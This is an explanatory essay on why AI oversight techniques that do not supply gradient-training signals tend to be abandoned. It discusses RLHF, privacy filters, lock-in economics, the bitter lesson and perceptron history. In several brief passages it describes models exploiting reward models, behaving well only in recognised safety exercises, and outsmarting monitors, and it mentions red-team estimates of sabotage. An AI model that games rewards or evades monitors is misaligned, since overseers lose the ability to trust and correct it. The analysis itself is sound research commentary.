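# Why AI oversight techniques that cannot plug into gradient training tend to be abandoned

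## The claim, and what it means for an oversight technique to fit gradient training

An AI oversight technique is any method for checking, constraining or correcting what an AI system does, during or after training. Examples include human ratings of a chatbot's answers, programs that scan text for dangerous content, lists of blocked words, and mathematical proofs that a system will stay within stated limits. A few of these methods are now standard at the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others have stayed in research papers or are used less than they once were.

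One proposed explanation, the fit hypothesis, is that an oversight technique's survival depends more on whether it can be used in gradient training than on how well it works. Developers build AI systems by gradient training, adjusting the numbers inside a neural network step by step, each time in the direction that lowers a numerical error or raises a numerical reward. A technique that supplies this error or reward can become part of training, and may improve as developers put more computing power into it. Other techniques have to work outside training. The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test, because the popular techniques tend to have several other advantages.

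### How developers make a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections inside the network. These weights start out random. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "somewhat standard" sequence of steps, called the training pipeline, that turns the untrained model into a usable product.

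In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The error is large when it gave the actual next token a low probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

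Supervised fine-tuning fixes this. Developers keep the same error measure but train on examples of good answers to questions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe led to ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 such examples by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3, a 2024 open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage has grown quickly. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales could use 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Training recipes have also become more elaborate, and some developers now train ten or more specialist models and then train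 one final model to reproduce their skills. But every stage still uses gradient steps to optimize a number.

### One weight, one update

Suppose a model had a single weight, w, and a single choice: when someone asks for a private person's home address, it either reveals the address or declines. Let the probability of revealing be 1/(1 + e^−w), so that w = 0 means 50%. The basic update rule of reinforcement learning, in the form Lambert starts from, is then

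change in w = step size × score × slope

where the slope measures how fast the log-probability of the answer just given rises as w rises. For revealing, the slope is one minus the probability of revealing, which is 0.5 at the start. Take a step size of 0.4. The model reveals the address and gets a score of −1, so w changes by 0.4 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.2, and the probability of revealing drops from 50% to 45%. Next time the model declines and gets +1. The slope for declining is −0.45, w changes by another −0.18, and the probability of revealing drops to about 41%. Real training does the same thing across billions of weights and, often, thousands or millions of batches of answers.

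The rule needs a score to multiply, so a reviewer's memo calling the answer careless cannot be used until someone turns it into a number. The score must also differ between better and worse answers, because if revealing and declining both earn +1, the upward and downward pushes on w cancel out on average. Training needs scores for a great many answers, so in practice each one must take little time and money to produce.

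The rule does not require the score to come from a neural network or to vary smoothly, because the slope comes from the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind much recent progress in mathematics and coding, the scorer can be a hand-written program. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes such scorers as "rule-based functions that compare model outputs against reference answers". Whether an oversight technique is learned or hand-written therefore does not determine whether it fits gradient training.

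### Human judgement as a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of turning oversight into a number. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. They are far too slow to judge every answer generated in training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate these choices and give any answer a single score.

The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that people prefer A. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice people made, which is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Gradient steps on that error train the reward model, whose scores are then used to update the language model. Lambert reports that InstructGPT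 used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to update the language model. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and hard optimisation against it exploits its errors.

Reducing raters' feedback to one number removes their reasons but not their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that the feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

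RLHF became standard anyway, but its success is weak evidence for the fit hypothesis, because it has several advantages and would probably have survived whichever one mattered most. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) explain its place as a "default ingredient" partly by fit, because developers can add it flexibly on top of other fine-tuning. They also say that it costs only a moderate amount, makes an erratic model more usable, and suppresses behaviour, such as insults, that companies want to get rid of for commercial reasons.

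### Three grades of fit

Bengio and colleagues sort safeguards by whether they act during training, at deployment or afterwards. This makes sense for policymakers, but it puts learned classifiers and hand-written filters together at the deployment stage. Testing the fit hypothesis requires sorting techniques by how they relate to learning.

An oversight technique fits gradient training most closely when it works as a training signal, meaning data, an error measure or a reward that changes the weights of the model under oversight, as RLHF does. A separate learned monitor fits less closely. It may be a second language model or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. Developers train the monitor by gradient steps too, and it benefits from the same chips, software and pretrained networks, but it runs beside the main model and doesn't change that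 model's weights. Methods that involve no learning, such as a written rule, a proof or a person reading the output, fit least closely.

A technique's grade depends on how developers use it. A written rule involves no learning if it only blocks answers, but it becomes a training signal if developers use it as a reward. Anyone who assigns grades after seeing which techniques survived can therefore choose grades that always confirm the hypothesis. The grade has to reflect how developers used the technique, or could readily have used it, when they decided whether to keep it.

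A technique can also work through gradient training and still fit today's training pipeline badly. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. Both techniques supply training signals, but Dung and Mai group them separately from RLHF and its relatives because they assume a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas in today's pipeline most abilities come from pretraining. Supplying a training signal seems to be necessary for the closest fit, but it doesn't guarantee an easy one.

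### "Do not reveal private addresses" in three forms

An instruction to share only the personal details a task requires can be turned into a reward score. A model writing to a hotel on someone's behalf, for example, earns points for completing the task and loses points for passing on an address the hotel did not need. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models in broadly this way to judge what information suits the context. Training on only about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while keeping task performance, and the gain carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test of AI assistants with human annotations. After training, there is no extra component to run, but there is also no separate part that anyone can inspect or switch off, because the caution is spread through the weights.

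The instruction can be implemented as a classifier, a second model that reads text and marks addresses without changing the language model that wrote it. OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter, whose "private_address" label covers "a specific location or address associated with a private person". Given the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", it masks both the name and the street address. On a standard benchmark covering several kinds of personal data, OpenAI reports 94% precision and 98% recall, so about 6% of its flags were wrong and it missed about 2% of the items it should have flagged. OpenAI warns in the model card that the filter can miss unusual names and mask public places by mistake, and recommends keeping human review where the stakes are high. Changing what counts as private requires fine-tuning the classifier further.

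As a text pattern, the instruction might be to mask any number followed by a capitalised word and then "Street", "St." or "Road". Anyone can read this rule, change it quickly and know exactly what it will do. It catches "12 Elm Street", but it also masks "10 Downing Street", which is a public address, and misses "12 3rd St.", because "3rd" is not a capitalised word. Real tools have the same problem. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the documentation of an open tool for finding personal data, lists pattern matching plus a checksum (an arithmetic test built into the number) for credit cards, but "custom logic and context" for locations. Number patterns also misfire when there is no checksum. Microsoft points out that a driver's licence number could be any nine-digit number.

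For addresses, then, the pattern is probably the least accurate method as well as the worst fit, so a developer would have had two good reasons to drop it. For credit card numbers, the pattern may be enough. A method's grade can also change easily depending on how it is used. OpenAI suggests using Privacy Filter to clean text before model training, where the classifier shapes the training data and so becomes part of the training signal.

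### What "abandoned" can mean

People say that a technique was abandoned when quite different things have happened to it.

A developer may have stopped using the technique. Showing this requires evidence that the developer once used it and later stopped, and outsiders seldom have both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how companies develop and safeguard their most advanced models as limited. Or the technique may have lost priority while staying in use, as RLHF has. Lambert recalls that in early 2023 RLHF took up much of the interest in the later stages of training. It is now one component among several, and most of the innovation is in verifiable rewards.

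Some techniques are converted into training signals that serve the same aim. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing protections rely too heavily on matching sensitive patterns, and recasts privacy and safety compliance as a reinforcement learning problem. Counting tools would show a loss for pattern matching, even though the aim was kept. Converting a technique into a training signal also need not displace external checks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* presents both a privacy module that developers attach to an agent and the reinforcement learning work of Lan and colleagues, and calls the two complementary.

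Other techniques remain in use for narrow tasks, such as pattern matching with checksums for card numbers. Some were never used, so they could not be abandoned. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification and no demonstration of debate built into a highly capable general system.

If the fit hypothesis is true, we would expect conversion. A stable niche counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which methods that fit poorly are abandoned however good they are. Non-adoption is weak evidence either way, since most research ideas in any field go unused.

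### The hypothesis and its rivals

The fit hypothesis is that an oversight technique that supplies a training signal will tend to outlast a more effective one that does not. This claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, while the milder claim that fit helps when other things are equal is hard to doubt and not very interesting.

At least four other explanations could account for a technique's disappearance, and they predict different patterns of abandonment. The technique may have worked worse than the alternative. It may have cost too much to run, which is one part of what researchers call the safety tax: the money, time or capability given up to make a system safer. Users or product teams may have disliked it. The law may have discouraged it or required something else.

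| Explanation | Techniques that should survive | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the pipeline | Those that supply a training signal, even where an outside check does better in tests | Outside checks stay in wide use while comparable training signals lapse |
| Effectiveness | Those that win comparative tests, whatever their grade | A method lapses although developers knew it was the better one |
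| Running cost | Those that are cheap per answer or per training example | Expensive methods persist where a cheap one does the job |
| Users and product teams | Those that improve the product or go unnoticed | A filter that annoys customers stays with no law behind it |
| Law | Those that a statute or official code demands | Use does not change when the rule takes effect |

The legal explanation is the newest. Bengio and colleagues list the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and South Korea's Basic Act on AI among the frameworks that have begun to turn safeguards into formal expectations. They judged it too early to assess the effects of these frameworks, most of which date from 2025.

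Several explanations often hold at once. Iterated amplification fits the pipeline badly and also needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai attribute its absence from leading systems to that expense. Debate is a more useful test because it supplies a training signal but, as far as they know, has still not been adopted in leading systems. Its many rounds and human judge make it expensive, so running cost looks like the better explanation, although Dung and Mai think replacing the judge with reward models might reduce that cost. Text patterns have the poorest fit but almost no running cost. If they persist in large deployed systems, their low cost outweighs their poor fit.

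Effectiveness can also decide between methods of the same grade. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, takes gradient steps directly from human comparisons, without a reward model. It is far simpler to run than reinforcement learning, and it spread quickly among open models. Yet Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" despite requiring a much larger investment in infrastructure. He says their updates generally help the model more, though he concedes that the benefit is hard to quantify. This does not refute the fit hypothesis, since both methods are training signals, but it suggests that developers will accept considerable inconvenience for better results.

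Two of the rival explanations, cost and effectiveness, are hard to separate from fit. Poor fit creates engineering costs, so a technique dropped for costing too much may have been dropped because it did not fit. The clearest way to separate the two is to count the one-off work of connecting a technique to the pipeline as fit, and the recurring expense of each use as running cost. Effectiveness is harder to separate, because a technique inside the pipeline attracts money, data and engineers, and after a few years it may have become the better one. A comparison made today could then suggest that developers chose it for its effectiveness when they chose it for convenience. The most important evidence is therefore how the techniques compared when developers chose between them.

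## Theoretical reasons why a method that fits can beat a better one

An example with invented numbers shows how a late comparison can mislead. Method A prevents 40% of a model's failures and works with the existing training pipeline. Method B prevents 60% but requires the developer to rebuild the pipeline. Whichever method the developer uses improves by 8 percentage points a year, because engineers fix its bugs and collect data on its mistakes. The developer picks A, and no one develops B beyond the research paper that introduced it.

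| Years after the choice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in use | 40% | 48% | 56% | 64% | 72% |
| B, left unused | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, if the developer had spent the first year rebuilding | – | 60% | 68% | 76% | 84% |

A overtakes B halfway through the third year. Anyone who tests both at the end of that year will find A better, by 64% to 60%, and may conclude that the developer chose A on merit. Nobody can test the version of B in the bottom row, which would have reached 76%.

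Choosing A could still be sensible. Suppose 100 failures a year would happen without oversight, and each method prevents failures all year at the rate it had at the start. If the developer has no oversight in place during the rebuild, A prevents 208 failures in the first four years and B prevents 204, so B moves ahead only in the fifth. If the rebuild takes two years, B does not catch up before both methods reach 100%. Running A during the rebuild would remove this disadvantage, leaving only the cost of the engineering work as a reason against B.

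The example assumes that use improves a method, that a developer would start with the weaker one, and that nobody works on B in the meantime. Each assumption has some theoretical support, though most of it comes from outside AI.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

The standard account of how adoption can determine which technology wins comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns to adoption. Not all technologies have it. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When technologies do have increasing returns, Arthur showed that an economy can get stuck with one that is not the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not shift it.

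Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a simple numerical version of the model. Call the two technologies steam and petrol. Half of all buyers lean towards petrol, which is worth 10 to them at the start, against 8 for steam. The other half have the opposite preference. Each technology gains 1 in value for every ten people who have already bought it. A petrol-leaning buyer therefore chooses steam when

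8 + (steam buyers ÷ 10) > 10 + (petrol buyers ÷ 10),

which happens once steam is more than 20 buyers ahead. From then on everybody buys steam, and its lead only grows.

Buyers arrive in random order, so the lead goes up and down like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. That difference eventually passes any fixed limit, so one technology is certain to take the whole market, although nobody can predict which. The odds can be uneven. If petrol-leaning buyers cared only half as much about their preference, and switched at a steam lead of 10, steam would win about two times in three. A good fit with the training pipeline could tilt the odds in the same way.

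Chance is probably the least important part of the model for AI oversight, because a lead of 20 takes about 400 purchases to build up on average and only a handful of companies train the largest models. In a second version of the model, which doesn't involve chance, every adopter has the same preferences. The first technology is worth 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while the second is worth 4 and rises by 3 for the same number. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes the first technology, which widens the gap for the next adopter, so everyone after that makes the same choice. After 90 adoptions the first technology is worth 19. The second would have been worth 31 after as many, but nobody ever adopts it. Method B is in much the same position once the work of rebuilding counts against it, even though it does better in tests from the beginning.

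*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the work, argued that when adoption improves a technology, historians cannot explain its win simply by its superiority, because that superiority is partly a result of winning. Arthur used the example of cars. Petrol seems to have taken its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of steam cars and large producers switched to petrol. Yet a NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Arthur expected that many discarded technologies would have done as well as the winners, or better, with equal development.

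Even in this model, lock-in is not inevitable. Two technologies can share a market if the gains from use level off or if they suit different conditions. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine both remained in use into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton. Pattern matching for credit card numbers may survive for a similar reason.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that avoidable lock-in happens much at all. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that the result depends on what people know. If nobody can tell that the second technology will be worth 31, choosing the first is bad luck, not an error. Anyone who can tell could make money by acquiring the second technology, selling it below cost to the first users, and recovering the loss once it has improved. An avoidable mistake therefore requires someone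 who knows about the better option and still fails to profit from it, which Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare.

The best-known example of lock-in also looks weaker than it once did. The economic historian Paul David argued that typists remain stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the rival Dvorak layout is much faster. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind this claim were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%. Puffert still defends the general idea, arguing that people usually can't foresee how a new technology will develop and that the theory was meant for such cases.

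The objection has some force for AI oversight, but less than for video recorders or keyboards. Many oversight techniques come from published research and have no owner who could subsidise the first users and charge the later ones. Much of the benefit of preventing failures also goes to the public and not to whoever paid for the technique. But a large developer uses its oversight techniques on one model after another, so it would collect much of the later benefit of B itself. If it could foresee the bottom row of the table, it would have a good reason to start rebuilding. Lock-in inside a single company therefore seems to need either poor foresight or a reason to care mostly about the next year or two.

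### The safety tax

Competition can supply that reason. The safety tax, or what a developer gives up for safety, matters more when rivals do not pay it.

Suppose a technique costs a developer $5 million and prevents accidents that would be expected to cost the developer $6 million and everyone else $24 million. A developer with no competitors would use it, for a net gain of $1 million. Now suppose that installing it also delays a product, which sends $3 million of sales to a rival. The full cost is then $8 million, so the developer skips the technique, even though it would have prevented $30 million of expected harm. If all the developers installed it at the same time, none would lose sales to the others, and each would again gain $1 million. An agreement or a law could therefore change the outcome even if the technique became no cheaper or better.

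This is a good explanation of why developers may prefer a cheap technique to an effective one, but it only partly supports the fit hypothesis. The delay in the example could come from rebuilding the pipeline, which is a matter of fit, or from paying reviewers to read every answer, which is a running cost.

A safety technique can also have a negative alignment tax, meaning that the developer gains from adopting it. RLHF had commercial benefits, so a developer might have paid for it with no interest in safety. If most surviving techniques are like this, their fit with gradient training may have had little to do with their survival.

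A low alignment tax doesn't guarantee that a technique works. In the 2025 talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown, presenting for Stephen McAleer, discussed the low-tax option of finishing a model's main training, including its reinforcement learning, and then adding a little RLHF. He agreed with McAleer that this would not be enough for highly capable systems. The model might learn to tell the safety exercises apart from real work and behave well only in the exercises. A developer under competitive pressure would still find the short final step attractive because it leaves the rest of the training pipeline unchanged.

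### The hardware lottery

How easy a method is to use also depends on what the developer already has. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea beats its rivals because it works well with existing chips and programming tools, rather than on its merits.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the general-purpose processors of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks require. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

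Hooker argues that the success of neural networks has since tilted the lottery in their favour. In 2020 a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, which made economic sense only if its intended use would last more than three years. Designers therefore optimised for operations they knew would still be in use, above all matrix multiplication. This makes unusual ideas harder to try. Capsule networks, for example, were designed to help computer vision systems handle rotated objects and the way parts make up wholes. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard networks.

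This is an example of Arthur's increasing returns in which the feedback runs through equipment. People build better chips for a popular method, and those chips make it more popular. The same feedback suggests which oversight techniques should be easy to adopt at first. A reward model is a neural network, so it can use the chips and software that a developer has already bought for the language model, and it benefits when they improve. Better chips don't make a human reviewer faster. A probe needs very little arithmetic, so its difficulty would be getting software that passes it the model's internal activations while the model is running.

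The method that wins the hardware lottery may also be the best one, and then it is hard to say whether it succeeded because of its quality or because it suited the available chips. Neural networks lost out for decades and then succeeded when someone found a new use for graphics chips, so a technique that developers drop today may return when the hardware changes.

### Do-able problems

Someone outside the company could in principle keep improving B until the developer could no longer ignore it. The sociologist Joan Fujimura's work on cancer research suggests why that might not happen. In 1987 she described how scientists look for "do-able" problems, ones they can turn into successful projects with the resources they have. A year later, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, she used interviews and laboratory observation to explain how one approach came to take up much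 of the field.

An experiment needs money, laboratory space, trained staff, materials and an audience for the results, all at the same time. Scientists also need publications to build a career. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would not support a project that expected no progress within five years. Switching approaches means hiring different people, buying different instruments and learning different skills, usually on a budget that changes little from year to year. So a scientist may have good reasons to avoid the most promising problem if nobody could finish it in time.

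The approach that spread through cancer research in the 1980s combined a theory, that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing "oncogenes", with standard techniques for manipulating DNA. Laboratories with different backgrounds could adopt this package and quickly have a workable project. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects in 1983, the first year it had a category for them, and 648 in 1987. Their funding rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. Some of the early growth may reflect researchers relabelling existing work to fit the new category, but Fujimura also found institutes replacing their leaders and changing whom they hired. By 1984, she writes, researchers were joining mainly because so many others already had.

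Fujimura explains why oncogene research spread so fast, not whether it deserved to. Her account does not imply that this research was worse science than what it displaced. Other kinds of cancer research continued alongside it.

AI safety researchers have their own package: a pretrained model anyone can download, a software library for fine-tuning it, and a public benchmark. A university group can use these to test a new reward or a new set of training examples within a few months. The group cannot rebuild a leading company's training pipeline, and may not be able to find out how it works. Methods like B would then receive less research long before any developer considered adopting them. A survey of developers would miss this, because they could only report on methods that were developed enough to consider.

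Do-ability predicts which methods researchers study, but only sometimes predicts which ones developers adopt, because much research that fits no existing pipeline is still do-able in a university. A mathematician can prove theorems about small networks with little equipment, publish them and win grants, whether or not any developer uses the results.

### The bitter lesson

Lock-in, the safety tax, the hardware lottery and do-ability are all reasons a worse method might win. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument that the better method usually wins in AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

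Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have about as much computing power as they have now. If that were true, the best way to improve a system would be to build in what they know about the task. Doing so works at first and is satisfying, but the knowledge doesn't grow by itself, so progress levels off. As computing power becomes far cheaper, a simpler method that can use more of it eventually overtakes the one with built-in knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computing power.

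He gives four main examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go some 20 years later, with the addition of learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes.

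These cases are a serious problem for the lock-in account. The losing methods were the incumbents, with the experts and the accumulated experience. In Go, "enormous initial efforts" went into avoiding search, and in chess most researchers pursued the approach based on human understanding. If use and investment were enough to keep a method ahead, these methods should have stayed ahead. In the example, Sutton's argument would be that A overtakes B because A can use more computation, and that B would have levelled off near 60% even if the developer had rebuilt the whole pipeline around it.

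Sutton's argument is weaker for oversight than for games for two reasons. He chose examples in which general methods won, and did not try to count the cases where they failed or where hand-built knowledge remained useful. More importantly, chess has a clear result, so everybody could see when a search program beat the expert-designed ones. But an oversight technique that misses a deception may leave no trace of the miss, so a developer could keep putting computation into a technique that gets better mainly at producing reassuring results.

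The bitter lesson also only partly supports the view that gradient training is what matters. Sutton recommends search as well as learning, and search needs no gradient steps. A program that looks for a mathematical proof, or tries millions of inputs to find one that makes a model misbehave, can use more computation without changing any weights. By Sutton's standard, such a program might be a good long-term choice even though it supplies no training signal.

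### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that successful systems still rely on human knowledge. People designed the structure of the networks behind the great advances in image recognition to handle objects appearing anywhere in a picture. Having a network learn to do this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, assemble the training examples and write the labels. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to describe such systems as free of human knowledge, because the human work has only moved elsewhere.

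Brooks adds that the systems perform worse because they lack some knowledge. One network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. Brooks also objected to the resources these systems need. He warned that chips were no longer improving at the old rate, that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computation while a brain needs 20, and that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. His own lesson is that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

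Brooks was right that training would become too expensive for almost everyone, but it has kept growing anyway. His point about hidden human work has held up better, although Sutton may not need to deny it. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks build in some kinds of invariance as well as convolution, the structure Brooks describes. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reads the bitter lesson as a warning only against engineering that encodes knowledge of a particular subject. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took ingenuity to invent but contains no specific knowledge about language.

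Applied to oversight, Brooks's accounting means that a fair comparison of A and B would include the cost of building the existing pipeline as well as the cost of rebuilding for B. A seems cheap because it fits into a pipeline that somebody has already paid for. If A is something like RLHF, the comparison would also include the continuing cost of the human judgements it learns from. A developer deciding what to do next will reasonably ignore what it has already spent, but that spending should count in judging which method was better from the start.

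### The sweet lesson

Jesse Hoogland's *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) builds on Sutton's observation to argue that solutions to AI safety should themselves scale with computing power, so that applying more of it to them reliably makes a system safer. If the systems under oversight keep growing and the oversight does not, a technique that works today may be useless in a few years. On this view, the ability to grow with the pipeline is part of a technique's quality, so a developer who prefers A to B for that reason is not choosing a worse technique.

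The essay lists six research directions that aim at this property, and they relate to training in quite different ways. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about a written safety specification before it answers, so using more computation when answering can make it safer. In debate, a longer exchange between AI systems should give more confidence in the result. AI control sets a red team against a blue team to estimate how likely a model is to get away with sabotage, and longer contests give more reliable estimates. Hoogland also includes sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into simpler features. They capture the most important features first, and larger ones capture more of what is going on in the model.

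Several oversight techniques work without changing the weights of the model they check. A sparse autoencoder, for example, can stay entirely outside the language model's training and still improve with more computation. Fitting into gradient training is apparently not the only way for a technique to scale, so a developer who accepts the sweet lesson has no reason to drop a technique just because it supplies no training signal.

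Extra computation can help or hurt a technique, depending on where the developer spends it. One reader replied to Hoogland that RLHF already improves with computation, but the evidence the reader cited is mixed. When a developer optimises a language model harder and harder against a fixed reward model, the score keeps rising while the true quality eventually falls. Making the reward model larger reduces this gap. A technique that fits the pipeline perfectly can therefore still get worse as the pipeline grows. For problems like this, Hoogland proposes that theorists study where a procedure would end up with unlimited resources and check that the end point is safe.

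In their talk, Brown and McAleer disagree about techniques outside training. McAleer expects that much more capable models will eventually outsmart the small, trustworthy models monitoring them. Brown thinks small models might still be able to monitor larger ones, because checking work is easier than doing it. If McAleer is right, a monitor must grow along with the model, and techniques that cannot use large amounts of computation will fail on merit. But if Brown is right, a modest outside check could remain effective for a long time, and developers would be wrong to drop it for not scaling.

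McAleer proposes training a strong grader against a second model that searches for behaviour that will fool it. Developers would then use the grader both during reinforcement learning and to monitor the finished system. Although this technique fits training best, it still depends on cases where people can check the right answer by other means, since otherwise nobody can tell when the second model has succeeded. Brown notes that a grader trained this way might be reliable on those cases and unreliable elsewhere.

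### What equal investment would have done

Arthur's and Sutton's accounts both imply that methods that fit the pipeline should outlast methods that do not, and after a few years should also beat them in comparative tests. So neither a complete list of survivors nor a benchmark run after the choice of method can show which account is right.

Arthur's and Sutton's mechanisms differ about the bottom row of the table. If Arthur's is at work, B would have improved at something like A's rate once engineers began to use it, and the developer has ended up with a worse method than it could have had. If Sutton's is, B would have stayed near 60% however much work went into it, and the developer has lost very little. The mechanism may differ between techniques. A hand-written list of blocked words probably can't be improved much, but this is much less obvious for a method of reading a model's activations.

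To observe that row, someone would have to develop the dropped method with as much money, time and talent as the winner received. Hooker admits that the hardware lottery has the same problem, because it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The closest substitute is a method that researchers abandoned and later retried with better tools, and neural networks are the most prominent case.

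## What the history of discarded machine learning approaches shows

Neural networks lost most of their support in AI research in the late 1960s, won much of it back in the late 1980s, and took over computer vision after 2012. Expert systems and hand-designed image features lost their leading positions despite having the experts, the tools and the money. In each case, researchers may have turned away because the approach gave worse results, because it fit poorly with the tools and funding available at the time, or both. Fit here means fit with those tools and funding, because gradient training was not yet standard for most of this period.

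### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. A 20-by-20 grid of light sensors fed 512 detectors through fixed connections, and connections with adjustable weights ran from the detectors to eight outputs. An output switched on when the weighted sum of the signals reaching it passed a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights could do a classification task, his training rule would find one in a finite number of steps.

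For some tasks, though, no setting works. The simplest is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights a and b and threshold t, the sum is 0 when both inputs are off. The output must then stay off, so t cannot be below 0. Each input alone must switch the output on, so a and b must both be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the output wrongly comes on when both inputs are on.

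One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves this. It comes on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the sum. With a = b = 1 and t = 0.5, the sum is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 0 when both are on, as required.

Researchers knew all this by 1961. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert went much further in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which analysed machines whose detectors each cover only part of an image. They proved that such a machine cannot determine whether the number of black squares is odd or even unless at least one detector covers the whole image. To determine whether a shape on a 100-by-100 grid is in one piece, the machine would need some detectors that cover many hundreds of points. An ordinary computer program can do either task easily.

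Minsky and Papert's proofs in *Perceptrons* covered machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for machines with more layers, and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how people still came to read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing.

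Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected to this reading in 1970. He pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a machine meant to imitate human perception need not do so either. He also said that Rosenblatt's group had always regarded the single-layer machine as a first step. But Block had no working method for training the later steps and could only say that their potential was mostly unexplored.

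### Why researchers left

By the time the book appeared, two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had spent years looking for a way to train more than one layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they had tried repeatedly, and their failure was his main reason for leaving the field around 1965. Engineers outside the field successfully used his rule for training a single layer, which is a form of gradient descent, to cancel echoes on telephone lines and correct distortion in modems.

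The group at Stanford Research Institute could not train a second layer either, and its money was running out. Around 1966 it switched to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols using explicit rules. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and then won funding from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to build a mobile robot.

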